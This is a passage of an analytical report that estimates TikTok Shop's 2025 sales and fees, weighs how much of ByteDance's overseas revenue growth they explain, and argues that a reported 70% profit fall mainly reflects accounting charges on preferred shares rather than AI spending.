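TikTok Shop probably accounts for between a sixth and a third of the roughly $19 billion in overseas revenue that ByteDance added in 2025. The shop's sales grew extremely fast that year, but TikTok keeps only a small part of each sale. In April 2026, 36Kr called the shop the main driver of ByteDance's growth abroad. That may well be true in South-East Asia, where the shop makes most of its sales, but it is probably not true of ByteDance's overseas business as a whole.

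### What the shop sold

TikTok doesn't publish its GMV, and the two main totals for 2025 differ widely. *TikTok Shop GMV nears $100 billion in 2025, sources say* (Xiao, 2026) put the total at nearly $100 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. If GMV grew by nearly 70%, the rate in the April figures, it rose by about $41 billion from about $59 billion in 2024.

Momentum Works, a consultancy in Singapore, and Tabcut, which sells TikTok sales data to merchants, estimate that shoppers bought $64.3 billion of goods through TikTok Shop in 2025, up 94%. That implies about $33 billion in 2024 and an increase of about $31 billion. South-East Asia accounted for $45.6 billion of the 2025 total and the United States for $15.1 billion. The remaining $3.6 billion came from other markets, including the UK, the EU, Japan and Latin America. Brazil contributed $0.4 billion within months of the shop's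 launch there, according to DealStreetAsia's *TikTok Shop hits $15.1b GMV in US as SEA doubles to $45.6b*.

A third firm, EchoTik, estimated $19 billion for July to September 2025, according to the news site The Keyword. This is close to Tabcut's figures. Tabcut and Momentum Works put the first half of the year at $26.2 billion (TechNode Global, 2025), which leaves $38.1 billion for the second half, or about $19 billion a quarter.

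The $100 billion figure in Xiao's article is probably too high. Xiao's sources put the fourth quarter at more than $25 billion. If the year's total was nearly $100 billion, the first three quarters must have averaged almost as much as the fourth, which included Black Friday. That would be very strange for a business growing by 70% a year.

The sources also ranked TikTok Shop fifth in the world for the year, behind eBay, but said it had passed eBay in the fourth quarter. eBay sold $20.1 billion of goods in the third quarter, or about $80 billion a year at that rate. With sales of nearly $100 billion, TikTok Shop would have been well ahead of eBay for the whole year, contrary to the ranking.

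A lower total removes both problems. Tabcut's $26.2 billion for the first half, EchoTik's $19 billion for the third quarter and Xiao's $25 billion for the fourth add up to about $70 billion. At that level, TikTok Shop finishes behind eBay for the year but ahead of it in the last quarter, as Xiao reported. Perhaps somebody multiplied the fourth-quarter figure by four to get an annual rate, and others mistook the result for the year's total. This is a guess, but it fits Momentum Works' forecast that the shop would not pass $100 billion until 2026.

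### How outsiders estimate sales

TikTok shows shoppers the price of each product and how many units the seller has sold. An analytics firm can record these numbers for a great many products, then record them again later. Suppose a lipstick costs $10 and its sales count rises from 12,000 to 15,000 during September. The firm multiplies the 3,000 new sales by $10 and counts $30,000 of GMV. It then adds up the totals for all the products it tracks to estimate GMV for the whole of TikTok Shop.

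This method can overestimate or underestimate sales. If half of the 3,000 buyers paid $7 in a flash sale, the true figure was $25,500, so the estimate is about 18% too high. Products that the firm doesn't track lower the estimate, unless it adds an allowance for them.

The estimates for the United States suggest that the method works reasonably well over a full year. Charm.io, another analytics company, put American sales in 2025 at more than $14 billion, according to Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2026), compared with Tabcut's $15.1 billion. The firms agree less about shorter periods. Tabcut estimates sales of $9.3 billion in the second half of the year, including about $4.5 billion in November and December, which leaves about $4.8 billion for July to October. EchoTik estimates between $4 billion and $4.5 billion for July to September alone.

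Agreement between such firms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all be using the sales counts displayed in TikTok's app. If those counts are misleading, every estimate based on them will be wrong in the same direction.

### Returned goods and Tokopedia

GMV figures often differ partly because some include orders that were later cancelled, returned or refunded and others don't. A chart in Bain's *Is Your Brand Ready for TikTok Shop?*, which draws partly on Momentum Works, includes these orders as long as the buyer had paid.

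Returns probably can't explain why Xiao's total is so much higher than Tabcut's, though. Tabcut's figures probably include most returned goods already, because an outside firm has no good way to subtract them. The analytics company FastMoss, which tracks the shop for sellers, writes in *TikTok Shop Seller Costs in the US (2026)* (2026) that return rates are hard to estimate from the outside.

Tokopedia explains more of the gap. TikTok took control of this Indonesian marketplace in early 2024, but Tabcut's estimates appear to leave it out. Momentum Works' *[New report] Southeast Asia's platform ecommerce reaches US$157.6b in 2025* (2026) includes it, and puts the combined South-East Asian GMV of TikTok Shop and Tokopedia at 65.7% of Shopee's, the largest in the region. Shopee's GMV was $83.2 billion, according to index.vn's *Competition between TikTok Shop and Shopee intensifies* (2026), so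 the combined figure is about $54.7 billion, which is $9.1 billion more than TikTok Shop's $45.6 billion.

The Indonesian figures lead to nearly the same result. *Businesses tap TikTok's creator economy to boost sales* (Khalisha, 2026) puts TikTok Shop's share of a $57.7 billion market at 38%, or $21.9 billion. Tabcut's figure for Indonesia is only $13.1 billion, and the $8.8 billion difference is about the size of Tokopedia. Adding Tokopedia to Tabcut's global total brings it to roughly $73 billion, still far below $100 billion.

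The "nearly 70%" growth in the April figures may cover TikTok Shop and Tokopedia together, while Tabcut's 94% covers TikTok Shop alone. Tokopedia's GMV fell from $16.3 billion in 2023, according to DealStreetAsia, to about $9 billion in 2025, while TikTok Shop's nearly doubled. If Tokopedia's GMV was $12 billion in 2024, the combined GMV rose from about $45 billion to $73 billion, or 62%. If it was $10 billion, the combined growth was 70%.

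ByteDance gains little revenue when a shopper moves from Tokopedia to TikTok Shop, because it already earns fees on Tokopedia's sales. TikTok Shop's GMV in Indonesia was $6.2 billion in 2024, in a market of $56.5 billion, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesia emerges as TikTok Shop's US$6.2b engine, second only to US*. In 2025 it rose by $6.9 billion, while the whole Indonesian market grew by only about $1.2 billion. Most of TikTok Shop's new sales there must therefore have come from other marketplaces, probably including Tokopedia.

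### What TikTok charges sellers

Estimating revenue from GMV starts with the fees that every seller has to pay. In the United States, TikTok charges 6% on most products, or about $3 on a $50 order, and this covers payment processing. The fee is based on what the customer pays plus any discount that TikTok funds, minus tax, according to Fit Small Business' *How Much Does TikTok Shop Take?*.

When a buyer returns a product, TikTok keeps a fifth of the fee, up to $5 per product, and refunds the rest. If buyers return 10% of what they order, TikTok earns 6% on the other 90% and 1.2% on the returns, or about 5.5% of GMV.

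The fees vary more in other countries, and several rose in 2025. The South-East Asian rates in the table come from Cube Asia, a market research firm, and show what ordinary sellers had to pay in February 2025. They exclude advertising, taxes and optional services.

| Market | Commission and mandatory fees in early 2025 | Main change affecting 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5–6% | None; the main rate was still 6% in mid-2026 |
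| United Kingdom | mostly 9% | Full year at 9%, after a rise from 5% in September 2024 |
| Five EU countries | 5% | None; the rise to 9% came in January 2026 |
| Thailand | 8–9% | New fee of 5.35% or 6.42% from 1 October |
| Vietnam | 5.6–8.8% | Top commission for official brand stores up from 5.7% to 7.7% in April |
| Philippines | 6.5–8.5% | Default commission up from 6.1% to 6.7% on 15 January |
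| Malaysia | 8–14% | Top commission up to 15.66% on 13 September |
| Indonesia | 0.9–7.2% | New fee of 4–6% on Tokopedia from 10 June |
| Singapore | 5–6.5% | |

The British and EU rates come from ChannelX's *TikTok Shop fees to rise to 9% in Europe* (2025). In both places, TikTok started with a low fee to attract sellers and raised it once the shop was established. The EU increase came too late to add to 2025 revenue.

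In South-East Asia, most of the increases took effect during the year. Leesa-nguansuk's *Online sellers hit by large increases in fees* (2025) reported the new charge in Thailand and an extra 1.07 baht per order for larger sellers. If the new charge came on top of the existing commission, it raised fees on Thai sales by about six percentage points for the last three months of the year, or perhaps a point and a half averaged over the whole year. VIR's *E-commerce giants raise commission fees* covered the Vietnamese increase, which applied for about nine months. In the Philippines, a notice in TikTok Shop's *What is Commission Fee?* set the new default rates for product categories without their own rate. TikTok also announced a fixed fee of 5 pesos per order there but charged only 3 pesos at first, in December, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Tiktok Shop to start charging sellers P5 processing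 fee this December* (2025).

TikTok raised its commission for Malaysian sellers in September 2024 and again in September 2025. The first increase probably contributed more to 2025 growth, because sellers paid the higher rates for about four months of 2024 but for all of 2025. It roughly doubled the commission on clothes, from 4.32% to between 8.1% and 10.26% including tax, and TikTok also raised its transaction fee, according to The Star's *TikTok Shop to increase seller transaction fees from to 2.16% to 3.78%* (2024). The second increase, reported in TechNave's *TikTok will raise its commission fees for local sellers from 13 September* (2025), affected only the end of 2025.

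Databoks' *Estimated seller fees on Shopee, Tokopedia, Lazada, and Blibli in Indonesia* (2025) lists the new fee only for Tokopedia. A 5% fee on Tokopedia's $9 billion of sales, charged for a little over half the year, comes to about $250 million.

These rates suggest that TikTok's basic fees came to between 7% and 9% of GMV in 2025. At 6%, fees on the $15.1 billion of American sales were about $0.9 billion. If fees in South-East Asia averaged 8% to 10%, they came to between $3.6 billion and $4.6 billion. Other markets added perhaps $0.2 billion to $0.3 billion. The total is around $5 billion, compared with ByteDance's overseas revenue of about $58 billion that year.

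### Advertising, delivery and vouchers

Sellers also buy advertising and delivery from TikTok, so its full take rate is higher than its basic fees. FastMoss estimates that selling on TikTok Shop costs a typical American seller about 30% of the price, including creators, delivery, advertising and returns. TikTok keeps only some of this, since the largest part usually goes to creators, who promote products in their videos for a commission. That commission averaged 13.07% in the United States in 2025, up from 12.27% the year before, according to DealStreetAsia's account of the Tabcut data.

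Taking out the creators' share leaves about 17% of the price. Some of that covers returned goods or goes to outside delivery firms, so TikTok's take rate in the United States, including sellers' advertising and its own delivery services, is perhaps 15%. This figure is rough because FastMoss estimates advertising spending from views and typical advertising prices.

Delivery can raise revenue without adding much profit. TikTok charges American sellers between $2.86 and $4.28 to store, pack and ship an item. On a $20 order, even the lower amount is more than twice the 6% commission, but TikTok has to pay for the storage and delivery. In 2025 many sellers still used their own carriers. TikTok ended that option in 2026, so some of the delivery revenue will only come in later years. The timing is similar for a promotion fee of 3.5% of GMV, which most sellers had moved to by 3 March 2026, according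 to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's Smart Promotion now costs sellers 3.5% of all GMV* (2026).

Vouchers could instead reduce the revenue that TikTok records. Modern Retail reported that TikTok has paid for coupons and cheap shipping to attract American shoppers, and Momentum Works says that subsidies and vouchers still explain much of the low pricing in South-East Asia. Suppose TikTok earns $10 in fees on a $100 sale and gives the buyer a $4 voucher. It might record $10 of revenue and $4 of marketing costs, or deduct the voucher and record only $6 of revenue. ByteDance hasn't said which method it uses. If it deducts vouchers, its take rate could be well below the share of sales that sellers pay in fees.

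Temasek's *e-Conomy SEA 2025 report* (2025) projected that e-commerce across South-East Asia would generate $41 billion of revenue on $185 billion of GMV in 2025, or 22%. TikTok Shop's ratio was probably lower, because its fees were still rising towards those of its rivals and the 22% may include retailers that sell their own stock and count the full price as revenue.

### How much growth this explains

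The table multiplies the added GMV by three possible take rates, all of which include sellers' advertising. Each percentage is the share of the $19.4 billion in added overseas revenue that the result would explain.

| Take rate, including sellers' advertising | GMV up $31bn (Tabcut) | GMV up $41bn (Xiao's total) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.1bn (16%) | $4.1bn (21%) |
| 15% | $4.7bn (24%) | $6.2bn (32%) |
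| 25% | $7.8bn (40%) | $10.3bn (53%) |

The rate would be 10% only if sellers bought very little advertising or vouchers cancelled much of it out. The 15% rate matches the rough American estimate, and 25% is higher than the benchmark for South-East Asian e-commerce as a whole.

TikTok Shop would have needed a take rate of 31% on Tabcut's figures, or 24% on Xiao's, to account for half of the overseas growth. It might have reached 24% in some countries, but 31% looks too high for the shop as a whole.

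The table assumes that the take rate was the same in both years. If it rose, TikTok also earned more on the sales it already had:

Added revenue = (new take rate × added GMV) + (rise in take rate × old GMV)

If the take rate, including sellers' advertising, rose from 12% in 2024 to 15% in 2025, the added GMV would bring in $4.7 billion at the new rate, on Tabcut's figures. The extra three percentage points on 2024's GMV of $33.2 billion would bring in another $1 billion. Together they would make up 29% of the overseas growth, compared with 24% if the rate had been 15% in both years.

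A larger rate increase adds more revenue if the shop was already large in 2024. With Xiao's total and a rise from 10% to 15%, TikTok would earn $6.2 billion on the sales added in 2025 and an extra $3 billion on the 2024 volume. Together, these would make up 47% of the overseas growth. This is about the best case for 36Kr's claim that the evidence allows, but it's unlikely because Xiao's total is doubtful and five percentage points is a large rise for one year. The American and EU rates didn't change, and some of the largest Asian increases came in the autumn.

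TikTok Shop's share of the growth also depends on the region. In the table below, the American total is again Sacra's estimate for 2024 plus growth of 30% to 50%. The last row compares the shop's sales outside the United States and South-East Asia with the results of TikTok's UK company, although the two cover slightly different countries.

| | Added GMV (Tabcut) | Added shop revenue at 15%, including sellers' advertising | Total added revenue |
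|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.1bn | $0.9bn | $8bn–$13.5bn |
| South-East Asia | $23bn | $3.5bn | $3bn–$8.4bn, with some other markets |
| UK, Europe, Latin America and others | $2bn | $0.3bn | $2.9bn |

In South-East Asia, the shop could account for between about 40% and all of the growth. The range is wide because the regional total is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from $19.4 billion. But the shop's sales there are so large relative to TikTok's other revenue that 36Kr's description could easily be right for this region.

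In the United States, TikTok Shop accounts for only about a tenth of the growth. Even at a take rate of 25%, including sellers' advertising, it would add $1.5 billion, less than a fifth of the total.

The last row is the most informative because the UK company's revenue grew almost as fast as ByteDance's overseas revenue overall, in a region where the shop was still small. Sacra attributes part of the region's growth to TikTok Shop, but if Tabcut's sales figures are even roughly right, the shop supplied only about a tenth of it. TikTok can evidently grow by nearly 50% in a year without much help from shopping.

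### Advertising and gifts

The main driver may have been advertising rather than the shop. The advertising research firm WARC forecast that TikTok's advertising revenue would rise by 24.5% to $32.4 billion in 2025 if the United States didn't ban the app, Marketing Dive reported. That would be an increase of about $6.4 billion, or a third of the added overseas revenue. It's about twice what the shop would add at a take rate of 10%, and more than it would add at 15%.

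However, WARC's forecast is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's totals. If advertising added $6.4 billion and the shop's fees and delivery added about $3 billion, another $10 billion must have come from elsewhere. The main candidate is live-stream gifts. Sacra estimates that live broadcasting brings in about 26% of ByteDance's revenue. If the share was the same abroad, it brought in roughly $10 billion there in 2024. Gift revenue would then have had to double in a year, and none of the reports on ByteDance's results describe such a jump.

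WARC's advertising figures may be too low. It estimated that a ban would put nearly $12 billion of American revenue at risk, while Sacra estimates that TikTok earned $27 billion in the United States in 2024. The shop can't account for the difference, since even its total American sales that year were only $9 billion. Either gifts bring in far more revenue in the United States than most descriptions of TikTok suggest, or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

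If advertising instead grew by 50%, in line with overseas revenue as a whole, it would have risen by $13 billion from WARC's 2024 figure, to $39 billion. The shop's fees would add $3 billion, and gifts would need to grow by only about $3 billion, or roughly a third. These figures are much more consistent with each other, and they imply that advertising was by far the largest source of overseas growth.

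WARC evidently didn't believe in an advertising boom of that size. The Keyword's *Global ad market expected to reach $1.19 trillion in 2025* (2025) reported a later WARC forecast that TikTok's advertising revenue would reach $45.2 billion by 2027, which is growth of only about 8% a year from $39 billion. ByteDance's overseas revenue may instead have risen by less than the leaks suggest, in which case the shop's share of the increase was larger. If the increase was $12 billion, for example, $4.7 billion from the shop would be 39% of it.

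### The advertising that the shop brings in

One could argue in defense of 36Kr's claim that advertising and the shop are one business. A merchant who opens a shop on TikTok has a new reason to advertise there, because viewers can buy the product without leaving the app. Bain similarly suggests that brands compare what they spend on TikTok and its shop with their combined spending on sites like YouTube and Amazon.

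The take rates of 15% and 25% already include sellers' advertising. But sellers would have to buy a very large amount of it for the shop to be the main driver of overseas growth. On Tabcut's figures, the shop would need a take rate of 31% to account for half of that growth. If basic fees and delivery supply 10 percentage points, advertising has to supply the other 21, or about $6.5 billion on the added GMV. That is slightly more than the whole increase in advertising that WARC forecast for TikTok, which includes ads from banks, film studios and car makers that sell nothing in the shop.

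Few sellers could afford to spend that much either. An American seller who spent 21% of the price on advertising, 13% on creators and 10% on fees and delivery would have 56% left to cover the product and every other cost. That is enough for some beauty brands, since a lipstick is cheap to make, but usually not for a seller of electronics. Creators also replace some advertising, because a merchant whose products already appear in hundreds of videos has less need to buy ads.

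Some of the advertising that shop sellers buy also replaces ads they were already buying on TikTok. A cosmetics brand might have spent $1 million in 2024 on TikTok ads that sent viewers to its own website, then opened a TikTok shop in 2025 and spent $1.2 million advertising that instead. All $1.2 million would look like revenue from the shop, but TikTok's ad revenue from the brand would have grown by only $200,000.

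The effect could be stronger in South-East Asia, where the shop has run longer and many small merchants sell mainly through TikTok. Christie Basil, an Indonesian designer of wedding gowns, told Khalisha that 80% to 90% of her customers come through the app. A business like hers might not advertise on TikTok if it couldn't find buyers there. The shop probably has much less effect on a multinational that already had a large advertising budget.

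To settle the question, ByteDance would have to publish its overseas revenue for 2024 and 2025, split into seller fees, advertising by shop sellers, other advertising and gifts, and explain how it accounts for vouchers. If seller fees and sellers' advertising together rose by more than about $9.7 billion, 36Kr was right about the shop, setting aside what those sellers would have spent on TikTok anyway. A precise GMV figure would help much less, because the take rate would still be a guess.

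## What the reported 70% fall in net profit measures

The 70% fall most likely describes net profit under international accounting standards, after ByteDance deducted a large rise in the value of its investors' preferred shares. That deduction involves no cash payment, and it grows when investors value the company more highly. If so, the fall is a poor measure of how AI spending affected the business. ByteDance has not published the size of the deduction, so this explanation relies on comparing the leaked profit figures with each other, with ByteDance's earlier results and with the accounts of similar companies.

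### The conflicting figures

ByteDance's profit for 2024 is the least disputed. The Information reported $33 billion, up 6%, according to eNCA's *TikTok fuels ByteDance revenue as US ban looms*, and Bloomberg gave the same amount. Profit figures for 2025 range from $9 billion to $50 billion.

| Period | Net profit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $33bn | Unnamed sources |
| January to September 2025 | about $40bn | Bloomberg's sources, December 2025 |
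| 2025 | roughly $50bn | Bloomberg's sources, December 2025 and May 2026 |
| 2025 | $9bn–$10bn | Calculations from the 70% fall, April 2026 |
| 2025 | $42bn | The Information's sources, September 2026 |

Lv and the South China Morning Post, whose estimate index.vn relayed, calculated the $9 billion and $10 billion figures from the 2024 profit. Neither reported seeing such a figure in ByteDance's accounts.

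A month after the April reports, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cited people who still put ByteDance's 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. They said it would pay for much of the company's 2026 capital expenditure, which could reach $70 billion. A profit of $10 billion would cover only a seventh of that.

### A $30 billion loss in one quarter

If the $40 billion for the first nine months and the $10 billion for the full year measure the same kind of profit, ByteDance lost about $30 billion between October and December. Its revenue in that quarter was probably around $55 billion, so its costs would have been about $85 billion, compared with a quarterly average of roughly $35 billion over the previous three quarters.

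Sacra accepts both profit figures and attributes the difference to a surge in AI investment in the second half. It's hard to see how AI could have added $50 billion of costs in three months. Bloomberg's May article implies that ByteDance's capital expenditure for the whole of 2025 was less than $35 billion, and most of that spending reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation.

A smaller problem is that the $42 billion figure leaves only $2 billion for the fourth quarter, after an average of more than $13 billion in each of the first three. The figures are rounded, and costs probably rose late in the year, but a drop of about 85% would still be very steep.

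The two outlets may have received figures for different kinds of profit. The Information reported that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, so it must have been between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. That leaves about the same amount for the second half of 2025, so profit did not collapse in those months.

To reach Bloomberg's $40 billion by September, ByteDance would have had to earn at least $18 billion in the third quarter, far more than in either of the two quarters before it. But the April sources said that heavy AI spending had already begun in that quarter. More likely, Bloomberg's sources were using a measure that gives a higher profit all year, although both outlets call their figure net profit.

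### Why a more valuable company can report a loss

Investors in young Chinese internet companies often buy convertible redeemable preferred shares. They can usually sell these shares back to the company only under certain conditions, for example if it has failed to list on a stock exchange by an agreed date.

Under IAS 32, an international accounting standard, a company first classifies such shares as equity (the owners' part of the company) or a liability (something the company owes), based on the terms of the contract and not the shares' name. The shares are a liability if the holders can demand cash, or could demand it after an event the company can't prevent, such as a failed listing.

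The right to convert can also create a liability. Under IAS 32, a company can generally treat that right as equity only if the holder exchanges a fixed amount for a fixed number of ordinary shares. Many investors' contracts don't meet this condition because they entitle the investor to extra shares if the company later sells new ones at a lower price.

A second standard, IFRS 9, covers how the company measures what it owes. Companies with shares like these often record the whole liability at fair value, the price at which willing parties would transfer it today, and re-estimate that price at the end of every reporting period. An increase counts as a loss and a decrease as a gain, except for changes caused by the company's own creditworthiness, which are normally recorded outside profit.

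Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares that convert into 10% of a company worth $1 billion, and the company records the shares as a liability. A year later the company is worth $1.5 billion, so the liability rises to $150 million and the company records a $50 million loss. If the business itself earned $60 million that year, net profit is $10 million, ignoring tax. If the company's value then falls to $1.2 billion, the liability falls to $120 million and the company adds a $30 million gain to its profit.

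The company makes no payment in either year. The investors' shares have changed in value, but the investors would normally collect any gain by selling to someone else. When a company lists, its preferred shares usually convert to ordinary ones, the liability becomes equity and these losses stop. The company would pay cash only if investors made it buy the shares back, and they have little reason to do that while the market price is far above the buyback price in their contract.

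At ByteDance the difference between those prices is probably very large. According to Sacra, the company has raised a total of $9.4 billion from investors, a few percent of its current value. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, first invested in 2017 at a valuation of about $20 billion. By early 2026 it was preparing to sell some of its shares at a valuation of $550 billion, according to *ByteDance Valued at $550 Billion As Major Private Equity Investor Eyes Exit*.

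Each dollar that General Atlantic invested in 2017 had therefore grown to about $27, ignoring any dilution from newly issued shares. If ByteDance booked General Atlantic's shares as a liability at fair value throughout, it has recorded the $26 increase as losses.

### Earlier losses of this kind

Most of ByteDance's 2021 net loss came from changes in the value of convertible securities. Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report on results the company had sent to its employees, put the net loss at $84.9 billion on revenue of $61.7 billion. The changes in value made up $75.6 billion of that loss, while the operating loss was $7.15 billion.

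In the first quarter of 2022, ByteDance made an operating profit but still reported a net loss of $4.7 billion, down from $29.1 billion a year earlier. Fox Business suggests that ByteDance may have lowered its own valuation during the Chinese government's crackdown on internet companies, which would have reduced the loss.

ByteDance issued these securities, so it records an unrealised loss when they rise in value. The article also defines an unrealised loss as a fall in a security's value before its owner has sold it, which applies to an investor rather than the issuer. Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* correctly links the loss to a rise in value. It relays an analysis by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which argued that the loss reflected ByteDance's valuation and not its ability to make money.

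The Chinese internet companies Meituan, best known for food delivery, and Kuaishou, Douyin's rival in short video, also reported losses of this kind around the time they listed in Hong Kong. The figures for Meituan come from Chen and Zhao (2019), in *Meituan Dianping’s Adjusted Loss Was Nearly 200% Higher in 2018*, and those for Kuaishou from KrASIA's *Kuaishou shares dive after first annual report*.

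| Company and year | Net loss | Loss after adjustment | Part of the loss that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan, 2018 | 115.5bn yuan | 8.5bn yuan | 93% |
| Kuaishou, 2020 | 116.6bn yuan | 7.9bn yuan | 93% |
| ByteDance, 2021 (securities only) | $84.9bn | $9.3bn | 89% |

Meituan's net loss far exceeded its revenue of 65.2 billion yuan. At Kuaishou, preferred shares accounted for 106.8 billion yuan of the loss, mainly because the company's valuation had risen. The phone maker Xiaomi is an even closer parallel. It reported a large net loss for 2017 but made a profit excluding such items.

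The adjusted result in Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2020* excludes the same two items Li Liang named, share-based pay and changes in the value of preferred shares. He evidently used a standard measure for companies of this type, but he gave no amounts.

In the same report, Kuaishou had a net loss of 19.3 billion yuan for the fourth quarter of 2020, but an adjusted loss of only 0.7 billion. When interest, tax and depreciation were also excluded, it had an adjusted profit of 0.9 billion. A reporter could have written an accurate story using any one of these figures, but each would have given readers a very different impression of the quarter.

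### Share options

The other item Li named was the cost of employees' share options. Under IFRS 2, the standard for share-based pay, a company usually estimates an option's value when granting it, then spreads that cost over the time the employee must work to earn it.

Suppose an engineer gets options worth $400,000 and earns a quarter of them each year for four years. The company treats each year's portion as a separate award. In the first year it records the full cost of the first portion, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. That comes to about $208,000, more than half of the total, so a company's costs jump soon after it grants more options.

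In December 2025, ByteDance told staff that the bonus pool for that year's performance review, which includes options, would be 35% larger than in the previous cycle, according to *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026). It also raised its budget for pay rises and the top and bottom of its pay ranges. Liang Rubo, the chief executive, wanted pay to stay ahead of top-tier levels in every market where ByteDance hires.

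Raising the bonus pool may have made the fourth quarter look worse than the rest of the year. If ByteDance had expected to pay $100 in bonuses for 2025, it would have set aside $25 a quarter, or $75 by September. Raising the pool to $135 would then have left $60 to record in the fourth quarter, more than twice the usual amount. The actual size of the pool isn't public, and any options granted in 2026 would mostly add to the costs of later years.

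Option costs can turn a profit into a loss. The Information reported an operating profit of more than $7 billion for 2020, but ByteDance later told employees that it had made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. The South China Morning Post's *TikTok-owner ByteDance sees revenue more than double but listing plans remain uncertain* attributed the loss to shares the company had given its employees.

Some of that $9 billion difference may come from errors in the leak, which also put revenue at about $37 billion when the official figure was $34.3 billion. But even if all the extra revenue had been profit, more than $6 billion would remain, and option costs are the obvious explanation.

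There is a good argument for counting option costs, because options are pay, and a company that stopped granting them would probably have to offer higher salaries. ByteDance also spends cash when it later buys back employees' shares, for which it offered $200.41 each in August 2025, according to Sacra. Leaving out changes in preferred shares gives a better picture of ByteDance's business, but excluding options as well makes it look more profitable than it is, especially when the company is competing for AI researchers.

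### Which profit The Information reports

The Information's figures for earlier years suggest that it reports ByteDance's net profit on an adjusted basis. In 2023 it put the company's 2022 net income at $15 billion, up 67%, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance Overseas Active Users Said to Jump 40% in 2022 Despite Slowdown*. That implies a profit of about $9 billion in 2021, but the results sent to employees showed a net loss of $84.9 billion for that year.

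Excluding the convertible securities explains most of the difference, but it still leaves a loss of $9.3 billion rather than a profit of $9 billion. The operating figures also differ. The Information put operating income for 2022 at $18 billion, up 80%, which implies $10 billion for 2021, but the results sent to employees showed an operating loss of $7.15 billion for that year.

Changes in preferred shares can't explain that $17 billion, because operating profit doesn't include them. Option costs are again the most likely explanation, although the amount is very large for a company with revenue of $61.7 billion, and the two sets of figures may differ in other ways too.

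The $42 billion for 2025 probably belongs to the same adjusted series, because it is 27% more than the $33 billion for 2024, and The Information's sources also reported 27% growth. If so, the figure is consistent with Li's statement, and net profit under international standards could still have fallen by more than 70%, as the April reports said.

This also means Lv and the South China Morning Post probably applied the 70% fall to the wrong starting figure. The correct one is ByteDance's 2024 net profit after changes in the value of preferred shares and option costs, and $33 billion seems to leave both out. ByteDance's buyback price rose from $171 a share to $189.90 in the year to March 2025, which would have added roughly $30 billion to its valuation. If preferred shares made up a fifth of the company, that rise led to a charge of about $6 billion. The 2024 profit would then be $27 billion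 before deducting any option costs, and a 70% fall would leave $8 billion.

### Whether the valuation rose enough

The profit figures of $42 billion and $10 billion differ by $32 billion. If preferred shares explain the difference, ByteDance's valuation must have risen a great deal in 2025.

ByteDance's valuation did rise. Sacra puts it at $312 billion to $315 billion in the company's March buyback and at more than $330 billion in August. Bloomberg's *ByteDance's Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025) reports that Capital Today, a Chinese venture capital firm, bought a block of shares in November at a price that valued the company at $480 billion. That implied a rise of $165 billion since March, and a fifth of that is $33 billion, almost exactly the amount needed.

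This is an inference, because the size of the preferred stake isn't public. A larger stake would also fit the $32 billion charge if ByteDance's accountants used a lower year-end valuation. The table starts from a valuation of $315 billion and shows the year-end valuation that would produce the charge for each of three possible stakes.

| Preferred shares as a part of the company | Rise in valuation needed | Valuation at the end of 2025 | Closest valuation reported |
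|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $160bn | $475bn | $480bn, the winning bid in November |
| 34% | $94bn | $409bn | Over $410bn, from the fund manager Fidelity |
| 60% | $53bn | $368bn | $360bn, the starting price in November |

The 34% comes from a rough check against 2021. ByteDance's last financing in late 2020 valued it at $180 billion, and an investor received an offer in 2021 that implied $400 billion, according to The Information. If those were the valuations at the end of 2020 and 2021, the $75.6 billion charge was 34% of the increase. If the company was worth only $350 billion at the end of 2021, the implied stake was about 44%.

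The 60% figure is Sacra's estimate of international investors' stake in ByteDance. It is a fairly generous upper limit on the proportion of the company held as preferred shares, because some of these investors probably bought ordinary shares from employees or early backers. However, some Chinese investors may also hold preferred shares.

However, the explanation fails if ByteDance valued the preferred shares at its own buyback price. The rise in that price from March to August added only about $15 billion to the company's valuation. Even if the preferred shares made up 60% of the company, the charge would be $9 billion, and option costs would have to account for most of the remaining $23 billion.

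The November price is probably better evidence of fair value than the buyback price. ByteDance sets the buyback price itself, while seven bidders competed in the November auction, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok owner ByteDance’s valuation hits $480bn after share sale (report)*. An auditor would find it hard to ignore a sale like that six weeks before the end of the year. But Capital Today paid only about $300 million, less than 0.1% of the company's value, so the auditor might not have relied on that sale alone.

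The timing also fits, because most of the rise in valuation came after August, so much of the charge would fall in the fourth quarter. Even if Bloomberg's $40 billion for the first nine months was net profit under international standards, a large fourth-quarter charge could have brought the year's total down to $10 billion. If the business earned another $10 billion in that quarter, the charge would have to be $40 billion, or 27% of the $150 billion rise in valuation between the August buyback and the November auction.

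Other one-off losses are less convincing explanations. ByteDance completed the restructuring of TikTok's American business in January 2026. Writing off the entire American entity before the deal would explain less than half of the $32 billion, since Sacra values the entity at about $14 billion.

Li's explanation fits ByteDance's past results and requires no implausible numbers, although he works for the company and had an obvious reason to reassure people about its profit. If AI spending were the main cause, profit would have fallen by $23 billion or more in a year when revenue grew by over $40 billion, and The Information's and Bloomberg's sources would both have been badly wrong. The people who briefed reporters in April may have seen a correct net profit figure and wrongly assumed that the AI spending they knew about had caused the fall.

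ByteDance could record the same kind of charge again in 2026. Caplight, which tracks trading in the shares of private companies, valued ByteDance at $630 billion in September, 董 reported. If the valuation ends the year at that level, up from $480 billion, and preferred shares still make up a fifth of the company, the rise in their value will reduce net profit by another $30 billion, regardless of how much ByteDance spends on AI.

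## What the AI spending cost and when it reaches profit

ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2025, but it probably deducted only $1 billion to $2 billion of that from the year's profit. Buying servers uses cash immediately but reduces profit mostly in later years, unlike a rise in the value of preferred shares, which reduces profit without using cash. Salaries, rented computing and marketing reduce profit immediately, but they would have had to grow by an implausible amount in six months to cut it by 70%.

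### What ByteDance spent in 2025

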